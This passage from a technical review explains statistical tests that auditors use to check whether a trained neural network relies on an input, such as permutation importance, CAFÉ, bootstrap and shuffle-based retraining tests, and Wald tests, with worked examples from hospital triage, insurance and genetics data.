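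Sood and Craven derive the same result from a formula. If the inputs are independent and the network adds up a separate contribution from each, an input's permutation importance under squared error is twice the covariance between its contribution and the outcome. If the input is pure noise, this covariance is zero, however large the contribution is.

The simulations used models with ten inputs. Five determined the outcome, and the other five had a smaller influence on the output as noise, so that each model was about 90% accurate. The error-based test found 93% of the relevant inputs, and on average only 3.7% of the inputs it flagged were irrelevant. This is a very good result for finding inputs that help the prediction. But all ten inputs affected the models' outputs, so an auditor who relied on the test to find which inputs the models *used* would have missed about half of them.

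For inputs that are neither ignored nor pure noise, a shuffle p-value below 5% may not mean that the average error changes, because the 5% guarantee covers the stricter hypothesis that the input is unrelated to everything else in the records. The paired interval is a better test for that change, at least with a large evaluation set. To find out whether the network uses the input, the auditor should look at the network's outputs.

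### Why the cases should be new

The argument about pure noise fails if the evaluation cases come from the training data. A flexible network can memorise the outcome for each record number, and shuffling the numbers then breaks this link and raises the training error. The rejection correctly shows that the network uses the record number, but it would be wrong to conclude that the number will help with new patients, for whom it is noise.

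Such memorising is easy with few cases. In *Testing for no effect in regression problems*, Ciszewski, Söhl and colleagues (2023) drew ten samples of ten cases in which two inputs determined the outcome almost exactly. They trained a neural network on each sample and on 200 copies of the sample with the outcomes shuffled. In five of the ten samples, the network fitted at least one set of shuffled outcomes better than the real ones. *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and Estimator* (2022) simulated 100 cases with two useful inputs and a growing number of useless ones, and found that importance computed from the training error was biased when the model overfitted, especially for the useless inputs.

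Held-out cases solve this problem because the trained network does not depend on them. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) gives the proof for a related test, in which a trained model scores cases from two groups. After training, the same fixed function produces every held-out score. If the groups do not differ, the scores are exchangeable, and counting shuffles gives a valid p-value even if the model was trained badly.

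Fisher and colleagues show that one can reuse the training data if the class of models is simple enough, because this limits the error in the estimated reliance of every model in the class. The result is little help for a network that can fit shuffled outcomes, but comparing training data with held-out data can still be informative. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) points out that an input that matters only on the training data may be a source of overfitting.

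Testing for a change in output is less demanding. If changing one input to a deterministic network changes its output on even a single record, including a training record, the network uses that input. This test needs no labels, so an auditor with few labelled cases can save them for measuring accuracy.

### Redundant inputs

Suppose the scanner type appears three times in the hospital's records: in the booking, in the bill and in the image file. Code each entry as 1 for portable and 0 for stationary, and call the entries a, b and c. A network with two ReLU units can compute

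max(0, a + b + c − 1) − max(0, a + b + c − 2)

which is 1 if at least two of the entries are 1, and 0 otherwise. In other words, the network takes a majority vote. When the auditor shuffles one column, the other two still agree and outvote it. No output changes, the importance and output change are both zero, and p is 1 for each of the three columns. The network nevertheless relies on the scanner type for everything it does. Its output does depend on each single entry, but only when the other two disagree, which never happens in these records.

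Averaging hides reliance less completely. If the outcome equals an input with variance 1, and the network averages k identical copies of that input, shuffling one copy raises the squared error by 2/k², while shuffling all the copies together raises it by 2. With ten copies, each has an importance of 0.02, a hundredth of their joint importance.

Auditors can fix this by shuffling redundant inputs as a block, so that all three scanner entries in a patient's record come from the same other patient. If the test then rejects, the network uses at least one of them. Choosing the blocks is difficult because even 20 inputs can form more than a million groups. Auditors can group columns that record the same thing, or follow the design of the network. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) follows the design for networks that predict partly through named concepts and partly through a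 side channel. It shuffles each channel as a whole 100 times on test data, and finds that accuracy depends more on the concepts than on the side channel.

Sood and Craven group measurements over time. They examined a network that predicts deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The network is recurrent, meaning that it processes a sequence step by step, and it has 76 inputs with 48 values each. Testing every value separately would take 3,648 tests, and shuffling a single hour might have little effect because the network could still use similar values from neighbouring hours. They instead swapped each input's whole series between patients, using 200 shuffles and 3,221 stays, and flagged 31 of the 76 inputs. In simulations where each method could name only as many inputs as were truly relevant, this approach found 92% of the relevant inputs, compared with 84% when they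 shuffled each time point separately.

To check the result, they retrained the hospital network on the 31 inputs alone, keeping only the hours that had mattered. The new network ranked a patient who died above one who survived 83.6% of the time, against 83.8% for the original and an average of 80.1% for networks with 31 randomly chosen inputs. The 31 inputs evidently carry nearly all the useful information, but the original network may still have used the other 45, just as the triage network used the admission desk.

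### Effects in a few cases

An average over all patients can hide a large effect on a few. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 evaluation patients are premature infants, and that shuffling the scanner type makes five of the network's correct answers about them wrong and corrects none. Among the other 990 patients, 35 answers become wrong and 35 become right. The overall error rate rises by half a point, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 2.2 points, so the auditor detects no effect. Among the infants, the error rate rises by 50 points. If changes for better and worse were equally likely, all five would be for the worse with probability 1/32, so even ten infants provide some evidence. The auditor must choose such groups in advance or correct for the number of groups tried.

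Tests based on the typical case are even less sensitive to rare effects. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) replaces the input with a standard value, such as its average in the training data, and counts the cases in which the error rises. If the median change is zero or less, the error should rise in at most half the cases. With 1,000 cases, a 5% test rejects this hypothesis when the error rises in 527 or more. The test needs only one altered run per case, its false-positive rate is exact for any sample size, and a few extreme errors cannot distort it.

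The test also works well when an input matters to most cases. Giesecke and colleagues trained networks with 19 inputs, 12 of which determined the outcome. In ten repetitions with 500 evaluation cases, the test found all 12 every time. With 100 cases, it missed two of the 12, each in two of the ten repetitions. But if the scanner type affected only the 70 patients whose answers changed in the earlier example, the count of rises would be 50, far below 527. The test would not reject, although the interval for the average rise excludes zero.

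Giesecke and colleagues also apply their test to subgroups. In data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders, education was not a significant predictor of default at the 1% level among all 7,500 evaluation cases. It was significant at the 5% level among the 4,029 single people but not among married people. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the thresholds differ and a non-significant result for married people doesn't show that the model ignores their education. The researchers claim only that they found evidence for single people and no comparable evidence for married people.

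### The CAFÉ audit

Mazhar and Galhotra's CAFÉ tests whether a deleted input still influences a network, directly or through other inputs. It uses the network's outputs rather than its errors. If the input has two values, CAFÉ compares the network's predictions for the same case under each value. If the input is continuous, it compares the predictions at the input's 10th and 90th percentiles.

Mazhar and Galhotra tested CAFÉ on simulated data from two standard benchmarks, one about car insurance and one about patient monitoring. Each time, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 960 cases and kept 240 for the audit. They tried to remove one input's influence by four methods, including retraining without its column. This gave 60 networks per benchmark, all of which still depended on the input to some degree, according to the simulation's true equations. Another 15 networks per benchmark,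 which used neither the input nor anything it affects, served as controls.

CAFÉ reports influence when the 5th percentile of the bootstrap averages is above zero. With 1,000 bootstrap samples for each network, this rule flagged all 120 networks that still depended on the input and none of the 30 controls. Permutation importance and three other methods that alter only the input's own entry flagged 75% of the 120 and missed all 30 that had been retrained without the column, as they did on the census data.

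False alarms were impossible here because the controls' predictions never change. A rule that flagged a network after one changed prediction would also have classified all 150 networks correctly, so the bootstrap contributed little to the perfect score. Resampling becomes useful when the auditor tolerates a small influence and has to judge whether the average influence in the wider population exceeds that tolerance.

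The bootstrap interval reflects only the choice of test cases, not mistakes about which inputs affect which. When Mazhar and Galhotra added a false link from the deleted input to one that the controls use, CAFÉ flagged 93% of the insurance controls and 80% of the patient-monitoring controls. They consider this failing safe because a false alarm leads to a review. Leaving out a real link is more dangerous because it can hide influence if no other declared route carries it to the network.

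Because CAFÉ records a change for every case, an auditor can examine subgroups without running the network again. In one simulation, the deleted input affected only a group that made up 10% of the population. The average change after retraining was 0.076, but within the group it was 0.39. An auditor who accepted any average below 0.1 would have approved that network. In another simulation, a removal method cut the average influence by 30% but raised it from 0.07 to 0.28 in a group that the input had barely affected.

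## Permutation and bootstrap tests that retrain the network

Training fits chance patterns in the sample along with real ones, so nearly every network responds a little even to a worthless input. An auditor who finds a small response may want to know whether it is larger than chance would produce. Running the trained network on altered records cannot show this, because the weights already reflect the chance patterns. Several statisticians have instead retrained the network on shuffled or redrawn data, often hundreds of times, to learn how strongly a network of the same design responds to an input by chance.

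### The mean squared slope

Their tests share a statistic. It takes the slope of the output with respect to input j at each of n cases, squares the slopes and averages them:

Tⱼ = average over all i of [∂f(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ]²

Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. Suppose a network computes x², where x has mean zero and variance one. The slope, 2x, averages zero even though the output depends on x, but the mean squared slope is 4. La Rocca and Perna (2015), in *Model Selection for Neural Network Models*, discuss other summaries, such as the mean absolute slope, which also avoids cancellation, and the largest and smallest slopes, which are common in finance. These summaries can rank the inputs differently.

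For the network 0.9x₂ from the earlier example, the slope is 0.9 everywhere, so T is 0.81 for X₂ and zero for X₁. Shuffling X₂ changes the output by a mean square of 1.62, exactly twice T. The two measures can differ by much more when the function is curved. Suppose the scanner entry x is 0 or 1, and the network's output is 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))). Switching the entry moves the output from almost 0 to almost 1, but the slope is only about 0.0009 at either value, and its square is less than a millionth. For an input with two values, comparing the outputs at those values is safer than using the slope.

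T also depends on each input's units. Recording age in months instead of years divides its slope by 12 and T by 144, so inputs need a common scale for their statistics to be comparable.

T cannot be negative, so chance makes it positive even when the input is useless. In the least-squares fit to 1,000 complete cases described earlier, the true weight of X₂ is zero, but the fitted weight has a standard error of about 0.07, so T for X₂ averages about 0.005. To judge whether an observed T is large, the analyst needs to know what values T takes when the input is useless.

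The null hypothesis is that the input is "useless", meaning that the slope with respect to it is zero everywhere in the best network of the chosen size. That is the network training would find with unlimited data and no bad luck in the optimization, not the network in use. If the chosen size is large enough to represent the true average outcome, the hypothesis is close to conditional independence, but only for averages. An input that changes the spread of outcomes but not their average still satisfies it.

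### White and Racine's bootstrap

Racine (1997), in *Consistent Significance Testing for Nonparametric Regression*, developed a forerunner of these tests for kernel regression, which predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of similar cases. Racine's method fits the outcomes with the tested input held at its mean, then adds prediction errors, drawn with replacement, back to the predictions. In the resulting artificial data, the outcome does not depend on the tested input, but the inputs keep their real values and correlations. Racine recommended 1,000 such data sets, with 100 further resamples of each to estimate a standard error. That takes about 101,000 fits, which would require a lot of computation if each one meant retraining a network.

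White and Racine's 2001 test for networks does without the artificial data and the second layer of resampling. Palma and Sartoris set out the steps:

1. Train the network and add up the squared slopes over all n cases. To test a group of inputs jointly, add up the slopes for every input in the group.
2. Draw n cases with replacement, keeping each outcome with its own inputs, and train again from the original weights.
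3. Calculate how far the sum of squared slopes has moved, with a correction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times, and reject the null hypothesis if the original sum exceeds the 95th percentile of the results.

Let w be the original weights, w′ the retrained weights, and m(xᵢ, w) the squared slope at case i, added up over the tested inputs. The quantity in step 3 is

sum over all i of [m(xᵢ, w′) − m(xᵢ, w) − ∇m(xᵢ, w)·(w′ − w)]

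where ∇m is the rate at which m changes as each weight changes.

The reason for the two subtractions is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose the original slope is 0.9 and retraining gives 0.95. The squared slope of the new network, 0.9025, is a poor guide to what chance would produce under the null hypothesis, because the bootstrap does not impose that hypothesis and the new slopes cluster around 0.9. The formula gives

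0.95² − 0.9² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0025 = 0.05²

This is the square of the change alone, and it is about the squared slope one would expect if the true slope were zero and the fitted slope missed it by 0.05. A network's slopes are nonlinear functions of its weights, so there is also a remainder, but it becomes negligible in large samples when the null hypothesis is true.

Starting from the original weights saves time, and the formula also depends on it. A network trained from a random start might compute almost the same function with its hidden units in a different order. The difference w′ − w would then be large even though the two functions were nearly the same, and the correction would be meaningless.

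White and Racine tried their tests in a small simulation and judged both the false-positive rate and the power to be reasonable. They then tested whether foreign exchange rates can be predicted. The rates contained information that improved predictions, but the predictive relationships changed over time. So even if a test on past data correctly finds that an input belongs in the network, the input may help little by the time the network is in use.

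Palma and Sartoris applied the method to 179 monthly values of the Brazilian exchange rate, from 1999 to 2013. If past changes in the rate don't help predict the next one, a network that uses them as inputs should have slopes of zero. With one past month as input, the statistic was 99.9, against a 5% threshold of 104.3 (p = 0.053). With ten past months tested together, it was 65.8, against a threshold of 41.0 (p = 0.036). They rejected the null hypothesis at the 10% level and concluded that traders could make unusual profits.

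That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Before testing, Palma and Sartoris searched networks with one to ten past months, one to ten hidden units and ten random starts. They tested the one-month network because it scored best on a criterion that balances fit against size, and the ten-month network because it fitted the sample best. The bootstrap repeated only the final training, so the p-values don't account for the search and are probably too small.

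An analyst can avoid this by repeating the search in every round. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) did this in a simpler test of whether a model predicts at all. The study shuffled the outcomes across patients 200 times and reran the entire analysis each time, including tuning the model's settings.

### Shuffling before training

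Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, create useless inputs by shuffling. Permutation importance shuffles an input after training, which breaks a link that the network already relies on. Mandel and Barnett shuffle it before training, so that the new network never has a real link to learn:

1. Train a network on the real data and calculate T for the tested input.
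2. Shuffle that input's column in the training data and leave everything else in place.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and calculate its T.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times. The p-value is the share of shuffled networks whose T is at least as large as the real one.

If the tested input is independent of the outcome and the other inputs, shuffling it does not change the distribution of the data. The argument from the eight-patient test then applies, and the false-positive rate is correct for a network of any size, even a badly trained one, as long as the real and shuffled data are treated identically. (Mandel and Barnett's p-value leaves out the real arrangement, but this hardly matters with 500 shuffles.) A poor fit in this case reduces power but does not create false positives, although Mandel and Barnett warn that the networks must fit well. Correlation between inputs does create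 false positives, and their rate rose to 32% in a simulation with highly correlated inputs.

The main simulations used 500 cases with four independent inputs, 500 shuffles per test and 500 repetitions. The outcome depended on the inputs linearly, through smooth curves, or through products of pairs of inputs that switched on and off with their sign. The test's false-positive rates in these three settings were 3.0%, 2.6% and 2.8% for networks with one hidden layer, and 5.6%, 2.4% and 2.6% for networks with two.

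Most of these rates are lower than chance can easily explain, since 500 repetitions of an exact 5% test should usually give between 3% and 7%. Mandel and Barnett call the test slightly conservative. The rates may be low because the real and shuffled data were treated differently, for instance if the tuning used only the real data. In the setting with products, the tested input still appears in a second product of the published formula when its own coefficient is zero, so it would still be useful. Either the formula contains a misprint, or the rates of 2.8% and 2.6% are not false-positive rates.

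Mandel and Barnett compared their test with linear regression and with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate smooth curve for each input. When the true effects were straight lines, both older methods were slightly more likely than the networks to detect weak effects. With smooth curves, linear regression lost much of its power, while the additive model and the networks did well. The networks were clearly better only when the effects were products of inputs, which neither older method can represent. An analyst who expects no such interactions gains little from training 500 networks.

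The same was true of real data on Parkinson's disease. The data covered 2,890 people, 1,760 of whom had the disease. Mandel and Barnett trained a network to predict each person's diagnosis from age, sex and a summary of the variants in each of five genes. Three of the genes had been linked to Parkinson's and two to other conditions.

| Gene | Linked to Parkinson's before | Linear model | Additive model | Network test |
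|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCA | Yes | 0.001 | 0.003 | < 0.001 |
| PLXNA4 | Yes | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| SPPL3 | Yes | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.086 |
| HBB | No | 0.652 | 0.292 | 0.756 |
| CD4 | No | 0.919 | 0.873 | 0.410 |

At the 5% level, the three methods agree on every gene. This is reassuring about the network test, but a regression that runs in seconds would have led to the same conclusions.

The p-value reported as "< 0.001" may be too low. All the other p-values from the network test are multiples of 0.002, which suggests 500 shuffles. If the test did use 500, a value below 0.001 means that no shuffled network matched the real one, and the corrected formula gives 1/501, or about 0.002.

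### Straight or curved effects

Mandel and Barnett's second test checks whether a network's response to an input is linear. Its null hypothesis is that the slope is the same for every case, whatever that slope is. If the response is linear, a simple summary such as "five points per year of age" describes it well.

The test subtracts the mean from the trained network's slopes and fits a smooth curve to what remains. If the slope is constant, the curve should be nearly flat. The test statistic is the average of the curve's squared coefficients, so it grows as the slopes show a clearer pattern.

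To test for a curved effect, Mandel and Barnett fit an additive model in which the tested input may have only a straight-line effect. They shuffle the model's residuals, the differences between the real and fitted outcomes, among the cases and add them back to the fitted values. A network trained on these new outcomes shows how much its slopes vary by chance when the true effect is straight. Shuffling the input itself would also remove any straight-line effect, which the null hypothesis allows. The inputs stay in place, as in Racine's method, so their correlations stay the same.

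In a simulation with 500 cases and five independent inputs, each input affected the outcome in a different way. A network with 40 hidden units learned the outcome, and every test used 500 shuffles. Over 300 repetitions, the test rejected the null hypothesis at these rates:

| Effect of the input | Term in the outcome | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.2x₁ | 5% |
| Parabola | 0.2x₂² | 100% |
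| Cubic curve | −0.2x₃³ | 100% |
| Wave | 0.2 sin(2x₄) | 86% |
| Sharp corner | −0.2 × absolute value of x₅ | 94% |

The straight line gives the false-positive rate, and the others give the power. The power is lowest for the wave, which Mandel and Barnett attribute to the difficulty of modelling a periodic function. These conditions were favourable because the true outcome was a sum of separate effects, as the additive model assumes. The model does not capture interactions unless the analyst includes them, and Mandel and Barnett advise against including any involving the tested input.

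A flat line is also straight, so failing to reject linearity does not show that an input has any effect. The analyst needs both the test for an effect and the test for a curve to describe an input's effect. Mandel and Barnett used both on 544 records from a study of concussion in teenagers. One network predicted a symptom score from symptom severity, an emotional score, a memory test and age. Severity had a curved effect (p < 0.001 in both tests). The emotional score had a clear effect (p < 0.001) with no sign of a curve (p = 0.912), and neither memory nor age had a detectable effect.

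A second network predicted the total score on a symptom questionnaire from two of its items, headache and dizziness, and two pupil measurements. The tests found straight-line effects of headache and dizziness and no detectable effect of the pupil measurements. Headache and dizziness count toward the total, so their effects were known in advance. But Mandel and Barnett's worst simulation, which had 32% false positives, used correlations taken from items on this same questionnaire. A small p-value from such data would therefore be weak evidence for an input whose effect is not already known.

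### Many inputs at once

Networks usually have many inputs, and testing each separately at the 5% level produces false alarms. With ten useless inputs and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm, called the familywise error rate, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate to at most 5% by testing each input at 0.5%, but it ignores any relation between the tests, so it is often stricter than necessary.

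La Rocca and Perna use a step-down procedure that Romano and Wolf published in 2005. It sets a threshold that the largest statistic among all the inputs would rarely exceed by chance, removes the inputs above that threshold, and repeats the comparison for the rest. Suppose three inputs have statistics of 50, 12 and 3, and chance alone would produce a maximum above 20 in only 5% of samples. The procedure rejects the null hypothesis for the input with 50. The 5% threshold for the remaining two is lower, say 9, so the procedure also rejects the null hypothesis for the input with 12, which a single round would have missed. If the threshold for the last input is 5, the procedure stops without rejecting its null hypothesis.

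To find the thresholds, La Rocca and Perna originally retrained the network on many random subsets of the data. They later switched to the pair bootstrap, which draws whole cases with replacement, as White and Racine did. Each training again starts from the original weights. For every input, they record how much its sum of squared slopes rises from the original network to the retrained one, without White and Racine's correction for the change in weights. The largest rises from all the rounds form the distribution of the maximum. Because all the inputs share the same retrained networks, the thresholds reflect how the inputs' statistics are related. To allow a few false rejections, the procedure can use the second or third largest rise instead.

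They tried this version on three simulated outcomes, each with ten inputs and with samples of 300 and 1,000 cases:

- The first outcome was itself the output of a network with two hidden units, plus noise, and depended on four inputs with correlations of 0.5.
- The second was a wave that spread out evenly from a central point, and depended on three inputs.
- The third combined a wave in the product of two inputs, a parabola in a third and straight lines in two more.

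The procedure identified exactly the right inputs for all three outcomes, in a sample of each size, when the network's settings were chosen by cross-validation, which tests each setting on cases left out of training. It used 1,999 bootstrap samples and a familywise error rate of 10%. For the third outcome with 300 cases, it needed two rounds. In the spreading wave, the average slopes were close to zero because rises on one side of the centre cancelled falls on the other, but the squared slopes still identified the inputs.

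They then varied the number of hidden units from two to eight and the weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small. They tested each combination on 500 simulated samples, with 999 bootstrap samples for each. The procedure failed on the spreading wave when the network had only two hidden units, and neither more data nor a different penalty fixed it. The failure follows from the null hypothesis, which concerns the best network of the chosen size. A network with two hidden units cannot represent such a wave, so even the best one may respond very little to inputs that matter.

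Two hidden units were enough for the first outcome, and adding more led to overfitting and worse selection, especially with 300 cases. A stronger penalty restored the good results. For the third outcome, the input with the parabolic effect was the hardest to detect.

These simulations involved about 63 million trainings, which was possible only because the networks were tiny. The bootstrap may behave differently in other settings, since its validity is in doubt when the true slope is exactly zero. *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (2026) likewise refits networks on bootstrap samples in simulations, without a theory of when this is valid.

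### The cost in trainings

Suppose the triage network has 20 inputs and takes one minute to train. The tests would then need the following numbers of additional trainings:

| Test | Trainings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the inputs of the fixed network | 0 | No training time |
| White and Racine, 1,000 bootstrap samples | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| La Rocca and Perna, 1,999 bootstrap samples | 1,999 | 33 hours |
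| Mandel and Barnett, test for any effect, 500 shuffles per input | 10,000 | 7 days |
| Mandel and Barnett, both tests | 20,000 | 14 days |

The bootstrap takes less computation because each retrained network can be used to test all 20 inputs, whereas shuffling requires new networks for each input. Starting from the original weights should also shorten each training. But if a network takes a day to train, the 10,000 trainings would take 27 years on one machine. Mandel and Barnett acknowledge that their method is impractical for very large networks.

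Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, speed up a related calculation, which measures how much accuracy a network loses when the developer removes an input. They replace the input with its mean, start from the weights of the full network, and train for only a few steps. Stopping early saves time and prevents overfitting. Their theory covers networks with very wide hidden layers.

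For an auditor, the stopping point also affects what the result means. In the deployed network 0.9x₂, replacing x₂ with its mean of zero makes the output zero and raises the error by 0.81. As training on complete data continues, the network learns to use x₁ instead, and the measured importance of X₂ falls from 0.81 to −0.19 at full retraining. The measure starts as a description of how much the deployed network relies on X₂ and ends as a description of how well a different network can do without it.

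### Comparing the deployed network with new ones

An auditor doesn't need to retrain the deployed network to show that it responds to an input. Finding one case where changing the input changes the output is enough. The retraining tests are designed to test whether the input helps predict the average outcome, using the trained network as an estimate of the real relationship. They also require the training data and the developer's training code, which an outside auditor may not have.

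An auditor who has both the deployed network and data to train a new one must choose which network to use in the first step of Mandel and Barnett's test. With the deployed network 0.9x₂, T is zero for X₁, every network trained on shuffled data has a larger T, and p is 1. If the auditor instead trains a new network on 1,000 complete cases, that network learns to use X₁, T is about 1, and the test rejects the null hypothesis. The data and shuffles are the same in both cases, but the first result describes the deployed network, while the second describes what can be learned from the data.

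Including the deployed network in the test can reveal faults that permutation importance misses. For example, the faulty network described earlier scores patients 40 points higher at one of two admission desks. If the desk is coded 0 or 1 and its effect is linear, the squared slope is 40², or 1,600. If the developer trained on 10,000 records in which outcomes scatter by about 20 points around their predicted values, new networks trained with the desk column shuffled would typically have squared slopes of around 0.16, so the test would reject the null hypothesis by a wide margin.

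The test assumes that the deployed network came from the same data and training procedure as the new ones. Here it evidently did not, so it would be wrong to conclude from the rejection that the desk helps to predict illness. Someone may have altered the weights, or the developer may have trained on corrupted records. If the fault is in the training code, however, every new network will have it too, and the deployed network will not stand out. The test can also mislead if the auditor and the developer use different settings. For example, if the auditor uses a stronger weight penalty, the new networks will have flatter slopes, and the deployed network will look unusually steep.

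Retrained networks could also help show whether training *usually* produces a network that uses an input, but the ones from these tests aren't suited to that. Mandel and Barnett's new networks learn from data in which the input is useless by design. The bootstrap networks learn from realistic data but start from the deployed network's weights, so they may stay closer to it than independently trained networks would. An auditor can instead draw 100 bootstrap samples, train a network on each from new random weights, and count the networks whose output changes by more than a chosen threshold. If 59 or more do, a 5% test rejects the hypothesis that at most half of all trainings would produce such a network. But all 100 samples come from the same original records, so the count can't show what would happen if those records were unusual.

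## Tests that use large-sample formulas instead of many retrainings

Retraining a network thousands of times shows how much a statistic varies by chance, but sometimes a formula gives the same answer after one training. In the simple case of the 1,000 triage patients, a formula gave a standard error of 0.83 points, and the resulting interval was nearly the same as the bootstrap interval. Such formulas work because the average of many independent numbers is close to normally distributed, almost regardless of how each number is distributed.

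In that example the network was fixed, so only the choice of patients varied. When training varies too, the formula must also describe how the trained weights, slopes or errors would differ in a new sample. This is possible if training comes close to the best network of its kind and the remaining variation follows a known distribution. Large networks often fail to meet these conditions, and readers can't tell from the p-value whether they were met.

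### The Wald test

The most traditional approach treats the network as a regression and tests its weights. The null hypothesis is that all the weights of input j are zero in the best network with m hidden units:

wⱼ₁ = wⱼ₂ = … = wⱼₘ = 0

To test a single weight, one divides the estimate by its standard error and squares the result. If the true weight is zero, this number follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable, and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The Wald test combines all of an input's weights into one statistic:

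W = ŵⱼᵀ Σ̂ⱼ⁻¹ ŵⱼ

Here ŵⱼ is the list of estimated weights, and Σ̂ⱼ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each varies and how they vary together. If the estimates are uncorrelated, W is the sum of the weights' squared ratios. Under the null hypothesis, W approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, so the 5% threshold for two hidden units is 5.99.

The covariance matrix comes from the curvature of the training error around its minimum. If the error rises steeply when a weight moves, the data determine that weight precisely and its variance is small. Let H be the matrix of these curvatures. Without a penalty, the covariance matrix is the inverse of H, which does not exist if the error is flat in some direction. McInerney and Burke therefore add a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the training error. The formula becomes

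Σ̂ = (H + 2λE)⁻¹ H (H + 2λE)⁻¹

where E is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The extra 2λ on the diagonal makes the inverse computable.

They applied the test to the 1,338 insurance records and the network with two hidden units:

| Input | Linear regression, p | Wald test, p |
|---|---|---|
| Age | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Male | 0.693 | 0.101 |
| Body mass index | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
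| Children | < 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Smoker | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| North-west region | 0.459 | 0.415 |
| South-east region | 0.031 | 0.080 |
| South-west region | 0.045 | 0.016 |

At the 5% level, the two methods disagree only about the south-east. One of the two weights for being male is significant by itself, but the two are not jointly significant. The joint test is the better guide because a single weight has no stable meaning.

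Age is significant in networks with two, three or five hidden units but not in those with four, although older customers clearly cost more.

### Why redundant hidden units break the test

To measure the false-positive rate, McInerney and Burke generated outcomes from known networks with six independent inputs, three or five of which were relevant. They then trained networks of the same size on 1,000 data sets for each setting, using ten random starts each time and a penalty of λ = 0.01. The 5% test rejected the null hypothesis for an irrelevant input at these rates:

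| Hidden units | Relevant inputs | 500 cases | 1,000 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 5.5% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 5 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 5 | 5.3% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 48.9% | 32.0% | 29.9% |

They conclude that the test fails when hidden units outnumber relevant inputs. The table supports a looser rule, because the test still worked with one more hidden unit than relevant inputs and failed only with twice as many. In the case with twice as many, the false-positive rate was still 30% with four times the data. Either rule is hard to apply in an audit, since the auditor runs the test to find out how many inputs are relevant.

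The failure comes from hidden units that add nothing, or almost nothing, to the network. Suppose hidden unit k has an outgoing weight aₖ of zero. The output changes with the incoming weight wⱼₖ at the rate

aₖ s′ₖ xⱼ = 0

so wⱼₖ can take any value without affecting the error. The curvature in that direction is zero, and there is no single true weight for the estimate to settle around. The same problem arises if two units compute the same weighted sum, or if a unit's sum is constant across cases. If a unit is only nearly redundant, its incoming weights can drift far from zero with little effect on the output, and the Wald test may mistake that drift for evidence. The simulated networks had no exactly redundant units by design, but six curves in three inputs are probably hard to tell apart.

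The ridge penalty lets the software compute a p-value more often without making the p-value correct. With six hidden units and three relevant inputs, 30% to 46% of the covariance matrices were usable without the penalty, depending on the sample size, and at least 96% were usable with it. But the false-positive rates of 30% to 49% come from networks trained with the penalty.

Modern networks have far more redundancy than this. With a million weights and 10,000 training records, the weights can shift slightly in at least 990,000 independent directions without changing any fitted output, to a first approximation. The full covariance matrix would also have a trillion entries. McInerney and Burke recommend a hidden layer no larger than the input layer. They choose its size by predictive accuracy and a criterion that penalises extra weights, but the p-values do not account for that choice.

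### Partial covariate-effect plots

A small p-value does not describe what the input does. In a linear regression the coefficient does that job, and McInerney and Burke construct a replacement for networks. They set input j to a value v for every case, average the outputs, and repeat with v + d:

β(v, d) = average over all i of [f(v + d, x₋ⱼ of case i) − f(v, x₋ⱼ of case i)]

A partial covariate-effect plot shows β for each starting value v. If the effect is linear, the plot is a flat line at the regression coefficient times d. For a binary input, the plot is a single point, the average effect of changing the input from 0 to 1.

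In the insurance network, the effect of age on charges is positive at every age, but it grows until about 45 and then shrinks. Body mass index raises charges only between about 20 and 35, whereas the linear regression adds $339 per unit at every value. Smoking adds an average of $23,850 in both models. Separate plots for smokers and non-smokers show that age and smoking interact, because among smokers the effect of age declines as they get older.

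The plot's 95% confidence band uses the same covariance matrix as the Wald test, so it fails when the test does. The curve itself only requires running the network on altered records, so an auditor can draw it for a network of any size. Increases and decreases can still cancel in the average, but plotting subgroups separately, as with the smokers, can reveal some of this.

### A formula for the mean squared slope

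Redundant units matter much less if the test concerns the function instead of the weights, because two sets of weights that give the same function also give the same test statistic. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) derives the large-sample distribution of one such statistic, the mean squared slope T, which the retraining tests also use. The null hypothesis is that the slope of the true average outcome with respect to the input is zero everywhere.

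The theory lets the hidden layer grow with the data, so that the network can eventually approximate any sufficiently smooth function. It must grow slowly enough for training to keep up. With K hidden units, d inputs and n cases, the condition is that

K^(2 + 1/d) × log K

grows no faster than n. With eight inputs, ten times as much data therefore allows less than three times as many hidden units. The proof also requires a single hidden layer of bounded, S-shaped units, and inputs that vary continuously. Known bounds on the complexity of deeper networks are too weak for the argument.

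Under the null hypothesis, T shrinks towards zero as n grows, but T multiplied by (n/log n)^((d+1)/(2d+1)) converges to a distribution built from chi-square variables. One can think of the network's chance error as a sum of many waves with random heights. The squared slope of each wave is proportional to a squared normal variable, which is a chi-square variable, and T adds these up with different weights. The exact formula divides this sum by a second weighted sum and multiplies the result by B², where B limits how rough the true function can be.

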